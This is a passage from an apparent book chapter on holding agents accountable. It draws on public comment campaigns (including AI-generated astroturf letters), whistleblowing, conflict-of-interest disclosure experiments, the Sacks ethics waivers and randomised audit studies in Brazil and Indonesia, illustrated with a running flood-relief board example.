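A more recent study, *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), used AI to match comments to 12,243 individual requirements in 29 rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69 per cent of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others. Among requirements within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Requirements that drew opposition changed about as often as those that drew support, and most revisions were to requirements that no commenter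 had addressed. Agencies evidently have many other reasons to revise a draft, possibly including private conversations.

Fan and Yao also summarise a study by Brian Libgober and Steven Rashin, who read comments on important financial rules and found few threats to involve the courts or Congress. Commenters may leave such threats unstated because everyone already understands them. Still, most comments seem to advise the agent, and someone who wants to alert the principal has to do that separately.

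### When to believe an alarm

A principal that relies on complaints also has to worry about false ones. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, model a legislator who has to accept or reject an agency's proposal and does not know what it would do. An informed outsider reports that the proposal is better or worse than the existing policy, and may be lying. Four conditions help the legislator learn from the report:

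- The outsider probably wants the same result as the legislator.
- The outsider faces a penalty for lying.
- An informed person has visibly paid a cost to act, which suggests that the matter is worth at least that much to them.
- Somebody may verify the report.

One of these four can be enough, although the legislator may learn very little from a weak version of it. If all four are absent, the legislator learns nothing.

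An Eastmere example shows how a penalty and verification work together. Suppose 400 households are waiting for grants and the board has wrongly skipped 20 of them. The assembly promises immediate payment to any household that the board has skipped, and early payment is worth £500 to each of the 400. If complaining carries no penalty and nobody checks, all 400 complain. Each complaint then has a 5 per cent chance of being true, the same as before the household complained, so the complaints don't help the assembly tell which households were skipped.

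Now suppose the assembly checks a quarter of the complaints at random against the dated application forms, believes the rest, and fines a household £2,000 for a false complaint. A household that lies has a 75 per cent chance of gaining £500 and a 25 per cent chance of losing £2,000, so on average it loses £125. Only the 20 skipped households complain, so the assembly can safely believe the complaints it does not check. If the fine is only £1,000, a lie gains £125 on average and all 400 households complain again. With no fine, lying is worthwhile unless the assembly checks every complaint.

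A large fine may deter a household that cannot remember which day it applied from complaining, so the assembly should punish only deliberate lies. Charging everyone to complain is worse. A £600 fee would deter every household for whom early payment is worth £500, including those the board really did skip, and poor households might not be able to pay even if they had far more at stake.

Rivals can do some of the checking without being paid. If a family would move ahead of its neighbours by claiming that it applied on 3 March, the neighbours have good reason to produce their own receipts. Lupia and McCubbins therefore suggest encouraging competition between groups that want opposite things. This works best when both sides know the facts and have a lot at stake, which is seldom true of the taxpayers who finance the fund.

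### When objecting costs almost nothing

Writing a letter used to take an evening, so 500 letters were good evidence that 500 people cared about an issue. Form letters and email weakened that evidence long before AI. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the published comments on proposed rules on regulations.gov, the US government's main website for them. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, although the early records are patchy. A few controversial proposals account for much of the total.

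Until September 2026, one person could also add a million to the official comment count on Regulations.gov. The comment form asked how many people an attached file represented, and the website added whatever number the sender typed. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that they tested this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, but the website had posted about 164,000. The government has since removed the question from the form.

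AI makes it easy to produce thousands of letters that all look different. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for greater Los Angeles was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing them through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the regulator's staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages. The board rejected the proposal seven to five.

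Five replies are too few to show how many of the emails were false, and nobody has established exactly how the campaign used AI. The emails may not have decided the vote, since almost 40 local governments opposed the fees and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. But with a margin that small, the board should have known whether the senders were real. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers later asked California's attorney general to investigate.

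Machine-written comments have not become common on every subject. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used a detection tool on 144 comments from two technical telecoms proceedings. The tool classed 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Most of the 144 came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. These proceedings had not attracted mass campaigns, so there was little to gain from faking public support.

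AI also helps people who have something real to say. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports an experiment on public commenting. People at every level of education found it easier to write a comment with AI, and reviewers rated the results more highly. Using AI did not improve people's understanding of the policy, so a well-written comment is now weaker evidence that its author knows the subject.

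The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would require agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could post one copy with a count instead of thousands of duplicates. Neither measure would have solved the problem in Los Angeles, because a human can submit a letter in someone else's name and a campaign can reword every copy. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted policy feedback, notes that such rewording defeats a standard method of finding duplicates and calls reliable detection an open problem.

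The assembly can avoid most of this by giving no weight to the number of objections. American law already lets agencies do this, because it requires them to consider the substance of comments, not their volume. A complaint that applicant number 14 applied a week later but received its money first is just as useful if a machine wrote it, because the assembly can check the dates. Numbers matter more when the question is what people want, but a survey of a random sample would answer that far more reliably than a count of the objections received.

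### Villagers and their clinics

Objections made face to face are much harder to fake. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson tested whether villagers in Uganda could improve their local clinics by monitoring them. At half of the 50 clinics in the trial, local organisations gave residents a report card on the clinic's performance, met separately with residents and staff, and brought the two groups together to agree on improvements that the residents would monitor. A year later, deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison areas, and more people used the clinics.

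Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson ran a similar but much larger programme, with 376 clinics and more than 14,000 households. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), they report modest improvements in treatment quality and patient satisfaction, but no effect on child deaths or on how many people used the clinics. They also found no evidence that monitoring by residents had caused the improvements.

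The larger trial deserves more weight, because a few unusual clinics could have strongly influenced the original result. Child mortality in Uganda had also fallen a great deal between the two trials, which left less room for improvement. Inviting Indonesian villagers to meetings about local road projects had weak effects on average too.

The residents had information, a meeting and a promise from the staff, but they could not dismiss a nurse or withhold a salary. District officials could, but the programme gave residents no reliable way to put pressure on them. That probably helps explain the disappointing result, though the trial did not test this explanation. If so, inviting flooded households to meet the board will probably achieve little unless the assembly is also prepared to act on what they say.

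### Insiders

Some misconduct is visible only to people inside the organisation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds detected by someone outside top management, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more than the Commission did.

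In 82 per cent of the cases in which the employee whistleblower's name was known, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Given that risk, it is surprising that any employees speak up. The study does not include frauds that nobody reported.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can receive up to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Such suits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14 per cent of frauds in other industries. Healthcare differs from those industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The researchers found no sign that the reward had led to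 more frivolous suits, perhaps because a whistleblower receives nothing unless the government recovers money.

A reward of this kind would suit an inspector who knows that a builder is overcharging the flood-relief fund, because the assembly could pay it from the money it recovers. It would not help a clerk who discovers that the board is paying friendly streets first, because every household there may be entitled to its grant, leaving nothing to recover. The clerk needs a way to report directly to the assembly and protection from dismissal by the chair.

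## Declaring conflicts of interest

People usually object after an agent has done something wrong. Rules on conflicts of interest apply earlier, when the agent has a reason to do wrong, whether or not it acts on that reason. Suppose Ruth Hale, one of the flood-relief board's five members, owns half of a building firm that repairs flooded homes. The firm makes £1,500 on a typical job, so every grant to one of its customers is worth about £750 to her. She has a conflict of interest for as long as she keeps both the seat and the shares, even if she ignores the money every time she votes.

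Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, defines a conflict of interest as a divergence between someone's professional responsibilities and their personal interests, or a clash between two sets of responsibilities. It cites research suggesting that the resulting bias is more often unconscious, although most people think of a conflicted professional as someone who knowingly misleads others for money. Hale may sincerely believe that the higher of two builders' quotations is usually the realistic one. Asking about her motives would therefore reveal little, and even the most honest person would need the same precautions if they owned the same shares.

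### Five responses

| Response | What Hale does | What the assembly has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Lists her shares in a register | Read the register and allow for her interest when judging her votes |
| Obtain consent | Explains her interest and asks permission to vote | Understand the facts well enough to decide, and accept the risk |
| Recuse | Leaves the room when a customer of the firm applies | Manage with four members or supply a substitute |
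| Divest | Sells her shares | Check that the sale is genuine |
| Be barred from office | Gives up the seat | Find someone else who understands building work |

The arrangements further down the table leave the assembly less to judge for itself, but they require Hale to give up more and deprive the board of more of her help.

A principal can give meaningful consent only if it knows what it is agreeing to. DeMott (2015) explains in *Defining agency and its scope* that, in American law, a principal can consent to an otherwise disloyal act only if the consent concerns a specific act or a type of act that can reasonably be expected. The agent must also deal in good faith and disclose every material fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. An entry reading "building interests" would not meet that standard, because the assembly would need to know how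 much of the firm Hale owns and how much of the firm's work comes from flooded homes.

The English rule against bias has long required judges with a conflict of interest to recuse themselves. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. For conflicts without such a direct financial interest, the modern test is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. It comes from the Westminster housing case, in which the councillors accused the auditor of bias, partly because he had announced his provisional findings at a press conference. The House of Lords applied the test and rejected the complaint.

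Recusal works best when conflicts are rare. If Hale's firm has customers in every street, she will be out of the room for most meetings, and the board will still need to set a general ceiling on grants, which also affects her profits. Sometimes everyone who could decide has the same conflict. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court justices ruled on federal judges' pay even though they had a financial interest in it, because every judge who could have replaced them had the same interest.

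Barring people with conflicting interests from office removes the conflict completely but can exclude good candidates. A 1789 law forbids the US treasury secretary to carry on a trade or business. In 1869 it prevented President Grant from appointing his first choice for the post, the department-store owner Alexander Stewart, who had offered to give his profits to charity while in office.

### The strict rule for trustees

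English law is especially strict with trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor still ordered him to hand over the lease and the profits to the child, while accepting that this made the trustee the only person who could not take the lease.

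The rule is this harsh because a court can rarely tell how hard the trustee tried to get the lease for the child. If trustees could keep whatever a landlord refused to give the child, they would have a reason to negotiate badly.

*Boardman v Phipps* (1966) shows how the rule can deter agents from helping the people they act for. A family trust owned a minority of the shares in a badly run textile company. The trust's solicitor, Tom Boardman, and one of its beneficiaries bought most of the other shares with their own money, using information they had obtained while acting for the trust. They reorganised the company, which earned the trust about £47,000 and the two men about £75,000. They had acted honestly but without fully informed consent. The House of Lords held by three to two that they must give up their profit, minus a generous payment for their work. A solicitor who knows of this case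 may decide not to intervene in a badly run company, which would leave the trust poorer. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), the UK Supreme Court nevertheless refused to relax the rule for defendants who said they would have made their profits anyway.

The rule for company directors is less strict. Under the Companies Act 2006, a director with an interest in a proposed deal must declare it to the other directors, and the company can then go ahead. The difference makes sense because a board can question the director and reject the deal, whereas a child cannot read a declaration. The assembly could reasonably accept declarations from Hale if it has a clerk who will read them, and should be stricter if it doesn't.

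### The coin-jar experiment

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*. The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's thesis describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers asked 147 students to play one of two roles. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers disclosed this to only some of the estimators. Advisers also recorded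 their private estimates and earned a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could see how much each adviser exaggerated.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
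| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4 but widened the gap between the advice and the estimator's guess by only about $2.50, a change that was not statistically significant. The estimators' errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell, though the evidence for the fall is borderline.

The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, despite the larger errors, because guesses that were too high and too low cancelled out. People without a conflict also tended to undervalue the jars, so some inflated advice was accidentally close to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Estimators had better information and kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure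 by hand. This time, disclosure did make estimators discount the advice significantly.

Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. They expect listeners to discount what they say, so they raise their figures to compensate, and they feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned. Hale might likewise argue harder for generous grants once everyone at the table knows about her firm.

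Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure for the US population that was 50 per cent too high or too low, along with similar figures for other questions. Some students read that the figure was random, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still moved towards the figures, whether high or low. Having other advice for comparison does seem to help. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice.

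Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added advisers' concern for their reputations to a coin-jar experiment and found that disclosure could still make matters worse. They also found that competition for clients may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary, but the assembly can't rely on that because the flood-relief board has no competitors.

### Pressure on the listener

A disclosure can also make people more willing to follow advice even though they trust it less. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain, reports six experiments on this effect. Once an adviser has admitted to earning money from a particular choice, refusing that choice means denying the adviser the money and hinting that the adviser is dishonest, so many people would rather comply. The students who handed over their unlocked phones to an experimenter seem to have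 felt a similar reluctance to give offence.

The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. If Hale tells a household in person that she owns half of the firm she is recommending, the household may feel obliged to hire it. The household would be freer to choose another builder if the assembly's clerk disclosed her stake in a note and gave it a week to decide.

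### When the agent can avoid the conflict

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest, which advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not do.

The study first repeated the earlier result. Advisers advised their partners on how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, and earned more if the partner guessed too high. The partners could see only nine of the dots. When advisers had to disclose how they were paid, their advice was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 when they didn't have to.

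In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a payment that created a conflict of interest and one that rewarded accuracy. Sixty-three per cent accepted the conflict when they didn't have to disclose it, compared with 33 per cent when they knew they would. Partners got within 10 dots of the right answer 35 per cent of the time with disclosure and 14 per cent without. Most of the advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons, and refusing cost them money on average.

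A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave similar results. Disclosure cut the share who accepted the conflict from 39 per cent to 16 per cent, but those who accepted it gave advice about 145 dots too high whether or not they had to disclose. Disclosure helped because more advisers refused the conflict, and there is no sign that it made conflicted advisers more honest.

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well, but in this version the researchers told partners whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outside a laboratory, people often don't notice that a disclosure is missing. Sah and Loewenstein cite evidence that films released without a screening for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't infer that the studio had something to hide.

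Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying, while a doctor's bias is much harder to spot. This is a good reason to doubt that patients can correct for a disclosed conflict. It matters less for Sah and Loewenstein's main result, which depends on what advisers do before anyone reads the disclosure. That result also has a clear limit, since a surgeon paid for each operation cannot easily avoid a financial interest in operating.

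### Payments to doctors

Drug companies buy meals and travel for many American doctors and pay them for talks and consulting. The District of Columbia required companies to report their marketing costs, and spending there, including gifts to doctors, trended downwards from 2007 to 2010. Sah and Loewenstein find this encouraging but cannot tell whether doctors or companies were responsible for the decline. The recession and the expiry of drug patents may also have contributed.

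Since 2014, a US federal website has listed industry payments to individual doctors. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda estimated in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021) that this disclosure reduced monthly payments by about 2 per cent on average. The fall was smaller among the doctors who had received the most.

Patients seem to have made little use of the information. In a national survey that Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues published in 2017, 65 per cent of patients had recently seen a doctor who had received industry money, but only 5 per cent of respondents knew whether their own doctor had. A patient who looked it up would still have to guess how much a free lunch had affected a prescription. Hospitals, insurers and researchers are better placed to use the website, because they can compare thousands of doctors and some can change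 what doctors are allowed to accept.

### Declarations that nobody checked

US federal judges must step aside from a case if they, their spouse or a minor child own even one share in a company that is a party to it, and the parties cannot waive this rule. Judges must also declare their shareholdings every year. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* compared these declarations with court records and found that 131 judges had heard 685 cases since 2010 involving companies in which they or their families owned shares.

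The judges had declared the holdings, so the evidence had been in official files for up to a decade, but nobody had systematically matched the two sets of records. Some judges blamed their clerks, and others said the software meant to catch conflicts had missed them because company names were misspelt. After the *Journal* contacted them, 56 judges arranged for the parties in 329 cases to be notified.

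The newspaper also found that about two-thirds of the judges' rulings on contested motions favoured their financial interests. Large companies have good lawyers and may win that often before any judge, so this isn't strong evidence of bias. But under a rule like the one in *Dimes*, the losing side does not have to prove that the shares made a difference. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring judges to report share trades promptly and requiring their declarations to be published in a searchable online database, so litigants can now check for themselves whether a judge holds shares in a party.

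### Declaration followed by permission

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while keeping his role at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to take part in certain official matters that affect their own finances. If an employee fully discloses the financial interest, an official can waive this restriction by finding in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work.

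David Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million of crypto investments, including at least $85 million of his own, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave him a waiver for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", meaning policies for the industry as a whole, as The Lever reported. He received a second waiver, for his AI investments, in June, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*.

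Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specialises in government ethics, told Michigan Public (2025) that these were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous, objective analysis, and compared them to an advance pardon. The broadcaster reported that Sacks and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. The Lever noted that President Trump had fired the head of the independent Office of Government Ethics a month before the first waiver.

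In his defence, the White House memo lists the assets Sacks gave up. Dolor (2025) reports in *David Sacks and Craft Ventures Sell $200,000,000 Worth of Crypto-Related Investments* that they included Bitcoin, shares in the crypto exchange Coinbase and stakes in several crypto funds. Sacks's spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. Stakes in private companies are also hard to sell quickly, and a government that excluded everyone with money in AI would lose many of the people who know the industry best. Unlike full-time officials, part-time advisers like Sacks cannot postpone capital gains tax when they sell assets to avoid a conflict.

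These arguments justify having waivers, but they don't show that Sacks's remaining stakes were small enough for one. The person who made that judgement worked for the president who had chosen him. Congress wrote the conflict rule to protect the public, so one of the public's agents was in effect consenting on the public's behalf to another agent's conflict. The waivers also covered a very broad type of decision. Publishing them did at least give critics something specific to object to.

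Reuters reported that Sacks left the post in March 2026 and told Bloomberg that his time as a special government employee had ended. Such employees may serve only 130 days, as Mitchell (2026) notes in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. In September 2025, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) had published a letter asking whether he had already exceeded that limit. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can influence decisions but has no formal power to make them, according to R&D World. In September 2026, CBS News still called him a top Trump adviser on AI in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

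### Conditions for a useful declaration

The assembly should ask for Hale's declaration before it appoints her, while she can still choose between the seat and the shares. If it waits until her first vote on a customer's grant, she may feel that disclosure is all anyone expects of her.

The declaration then has to reach somebody who can act on it. A household waiting for a grant can do little if it learns that Hale, a board member, owns a building firm, but the assembly's clerk can keep her out of the vote, ask an independent surveyor for a second quotation, or tell her to sell the firm.

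Someone also has to compare the declarations with the board's decisions. If every grant entry names the builder, the clerk can check those names against the register each week and hold back payments to Hale's firm if she took part in the decision. This would catch a forgotten recusal or a careless entry, as long as the clerk can recognize misspelled names. It would not catch Hale if she had put her shares in her cousin's name and left them off the register.

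## Audit

Audit is the usual form of police-patrol oversight, so it doesn't depend on honest declarations or on complaints from households. An auditor could find shares that Ruth Hale had put in her cousin's name by checking who owns each builder the flood-relief fund has paid. The households whose homes her firm repairs may have no complaint, because the fund pays the bills.

### The steps of an audit

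An auditor chooses whom to examine, compares their records with independently gathered facts, reports the findings, and passes them to someone who can punish. Brazil's programme for auditing municipalities, which began in 2003, included all of these steps, as Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) explain in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*

The federal comptroller's office chose municipalities by public lottery, usually 60 at a time, from nearly all those with up to 500,000 inhabitants. It then randomly selected projects to examine, such as building a school or buying medicine. Auditors who found signs of corruption in another project had to ask the central office for a new inspection order.

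A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each municipality, reading the accounts and visiting the works. The visits mattered because common frauds included firms that existed only on paper and fake receipts, which match the ledger entries they were made to support. In Eastmere, an auditor can check an inspector's record of 31 centimetres of water by visiting the house and measuring the tidemark on the wall, instead of relying only on the board's files.

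The central office published each report online and sent it to the federal audit court. Prosecutors and the federal police could then take legal action.

A lottery makes it hard for an agent to predict an audit or bribe its way off the list. It also gives the principal a fair estimate of how much goes wrong overall. But it is a poor way to find rare offences. If 20 of the board's 2,000 grants are fraudulent and the auditor examines 100 at random, the sample will contain one of them on average and has a 36 per cent chance of containing none.

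Auditors who know where to look can do better than random selection. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. But if all audits are targeted, anyone who knows they are not a target has no reason to fear one. The assembly could deal with this by giving every grant a small chance of an audit and adding extra checks where the auditor is suspicious.

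### When cheating pays

Audits can prevent misconduct as well as uncover it. An agent who cares only about money will be honest if

chance of audit × chance of detection × chance of sanction × size of sanction > gain from cheating.

Suppose an Eastmere inspector can earn a £100 bribe by recording 31 centimetres in a home that had 29, which makes the home eligible for a grant. The auditor checks 5 per cent of homes and detects 60 per cent of the false measurements in them. Half of the inspectors caught are penalised, and each loses £2,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × £2,000, or £30, which is less than the bribe. Taking the bribe pays unless the auditor checks at least one home in six.

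The assembly could also try to change the other numbers.

| Change | Expected loss from one false entry |
|---|---|
| None | £30 |
| Auditor recognises every false measurement | £50 |
| Every inspector caught receives the penalty | £60 |
| Both of these | £100 |
| Penalty doubles to £4,000 | £60 |
| Auditor checks one home in five | £120 |

Even with perfect auditors and certain punishment, the expected penalty would only equal the bribe if one home in twenty were audited. Because the factors multiply, the expected penalty is zero if any factor is zero. If the assembly never punishes anyone, even auditing every home would not deter bribery.

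A very large penalty may be cheaper than audits, but it may not be able to replace them. At the original odds, anything above about £6,700 would be enough. But an inspector may not have that much money, and a tribunal may hesitate to impose such a fine for two centimetres, which would lower the chance of a sanction.

The penalty should also increase with the number of false measurements. Suppose an inspector faces a single £2,000 penalty regardless of that number. An inspector who falsifies 50 earns £5,000 and has about a 53 per cent chance of being penalised, so the expected loss is only about £1,060. If the auditor finds one false measurement, they should check the inspector's other homes, and the assembly should charge a penalty for each false measurement found.

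The inspector acts on what they believe the odds are, and they may be wrong. A new audit programme can therefore deter people before it has caught anyone, and stop deterring them if they notice that nothing happens to those it catches.

### Village roads in Indonesia

The best test of making audits more likely comes from Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel under a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its government's usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived, or by claiming wages for neighbours who had worked for nothing.

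A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of an audit by the government's development audit agency. Olken chose some subdistricts by lottery and told their villages, after they had received their budgets but before they started building, that the agency would certainly audit them. He assigned whole subdistricts because an audit in one village might make officials in the next nervous. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The findings could lead to criminal charges, though prosecutions of village officials were rare.

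Olken measured theft separately from the government's audits. After the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, in every road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so his team measured normal losses by building four short test roads from which they knew nothing had been stolen.

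| Share of reported spending that was missing | Audit unlikely | Audit certain |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Roads and related works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% |

Olken concludes that the certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or roughly 30 per cent of its original level. The result for roads alone is only borderline statistically significant and falls to 4.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the result that includes related works is firmer. Olken also calculated that the audits saved more than they cost.

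The fall in missing spending seems to have come from the threat of an audit. In each of the chosen subdistricts, the agency audited one village during construction and again afterwards, and audited the others only after the engineers had taken their measurements. Missing spending fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the auditors' corrections on site probably made little difference.

Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The deterrence condition suggests this was because only the chance of an audit had changed, rising to 100 per cent, while the other factors stayed the same. The auditors reported a problem in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure. Half the villages had kept the daily expenditure ledger incorrectly, and 38 per cent had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. A missing receipt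 is grounds for suspicion but not enough to convict anyone. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose from an embarrassing meeting, and Olken estimated that missing spending in their villages fell to about 6 per cent.

Some officials may have switched to a kind of favouritism that the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These increases are large because only about 30 per cent of households had such work. Olken found no significant increase in jobs for other people with close social ties in the village. We would expect one if project heads had hired relatives because they were trustworthy workers who would help the project pass its audit.

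### Why the villagers did less than the auditors

Olken used the same roads to test whether villagers could do the auditors' job. The building team had to explain its spending at three public meetings. But Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decided who received one. In some villages, Olken's staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others, they also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations and read out a summary of the answers.

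Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. Corruption was somewhat more likely to come up at meetings. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The invitations did substantially reduce the theft of wages. A worker who learns that the team has billed for their unpaid labour can demand the money, so they have a personal reason to come and argue. Nobody has the same reason to argue about missing gravel, which leaves each villager with only a slightly worse road. Materials, however, made up most of the spending. Villagers seemed to know more about theft of materials than about theft of wages, so a lack of information does not explain the difference. Like holders of rights, they mostly pursued the losses that hurt them personally.

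Comment forms reduced missing spending when schoolchildren took them home, but not when hamlet and neighbourhood heads handed them out, probably because the village elite could then steer the forms to its supporters. The flood-relief board should therefore not choose which households receive the assembly's questionnaire about the board.

### Brazilian mayors and the courts

Olken measured the effect of expecting an audit, while Avis and colleagues measured the effect of having already had one. By February 2015, the Brazilian lotteries had led to 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some municipalities had been audited more than once. Among those drawn in the later lotteries, the researchers compared municipalities that had been audited before with those receiving their first audit. Earlier lotteries had randomly determined which group each municipality was in, and both groups had the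 same odds of being drawn in the later ones.

Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in municipalities with a previous audit. This figure understates the programme's full effect if the lotteries also deterred mayors who had never been drawn, because those mayors are in the comparison group. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 30 per cent fall in Indonesia, where most villages without the promised audit had little reason to expect one.

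A past audit matters even though the lottery gives everyone the same chance, probably because mayors don't know how many lotteries there will be and so judge their risk partly from experience. Mayors also seem to learn from their neighbours. Where local media could carry the news, each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by about 7.5 per cent.

An audit could reduce corruption by helping voters remove bad mayors, or by making mayors fear the next election or the courts. Avis and colleagues built a model to separate these effects and attributed 72 per cent of the reduction to fear of legal penalties. A past audit made a police crackdown or conviction 20 per cent more likely. In the model, a 10 per cent increase in legal penalties reduces corruption by 9.8 per cent. A 10 per cent increase in the chance of an audit reduces it by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors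 and 9.3 per cent among second-term mayors, who cannot run again immediately.

The 8 per cent estimate comes from a lottery, so it deserves more trust than the 72 per cent estimate, which depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors think. Both are at least consistent with the deterrence condition, since auditors in Brazil could pass their findings to prosecutors, who sometimes acted on them.

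Avis and colleagues found no evidence that mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better. They also found no reduction in mismanagement that did not involve corruption. That makes sense, because a mayor who wastes money through incompetence has no gain for a penalty to outweigh.

### An effect that faded in Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico's comptroller has audited municipalities regularly for decades, in an order set in advance, so the schedule largely determined whether a report came out shortly before an election or after it. Gustavo Bobonis, Luis Cámara Fuertes and Rainer Schwabe used this schedule in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (2016) to compare municipalities whose reports came out at different times.

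Corruption was considerably lower in municipalities where voters would see the audit report before they voted, and mayors there won re-election more often. But the next round of audits found no less corruption in those municipalities than in the others. The researchers suggest that voters had re-elected mayors who behaved well because a report was due before the election, rather than mayors who were honest.

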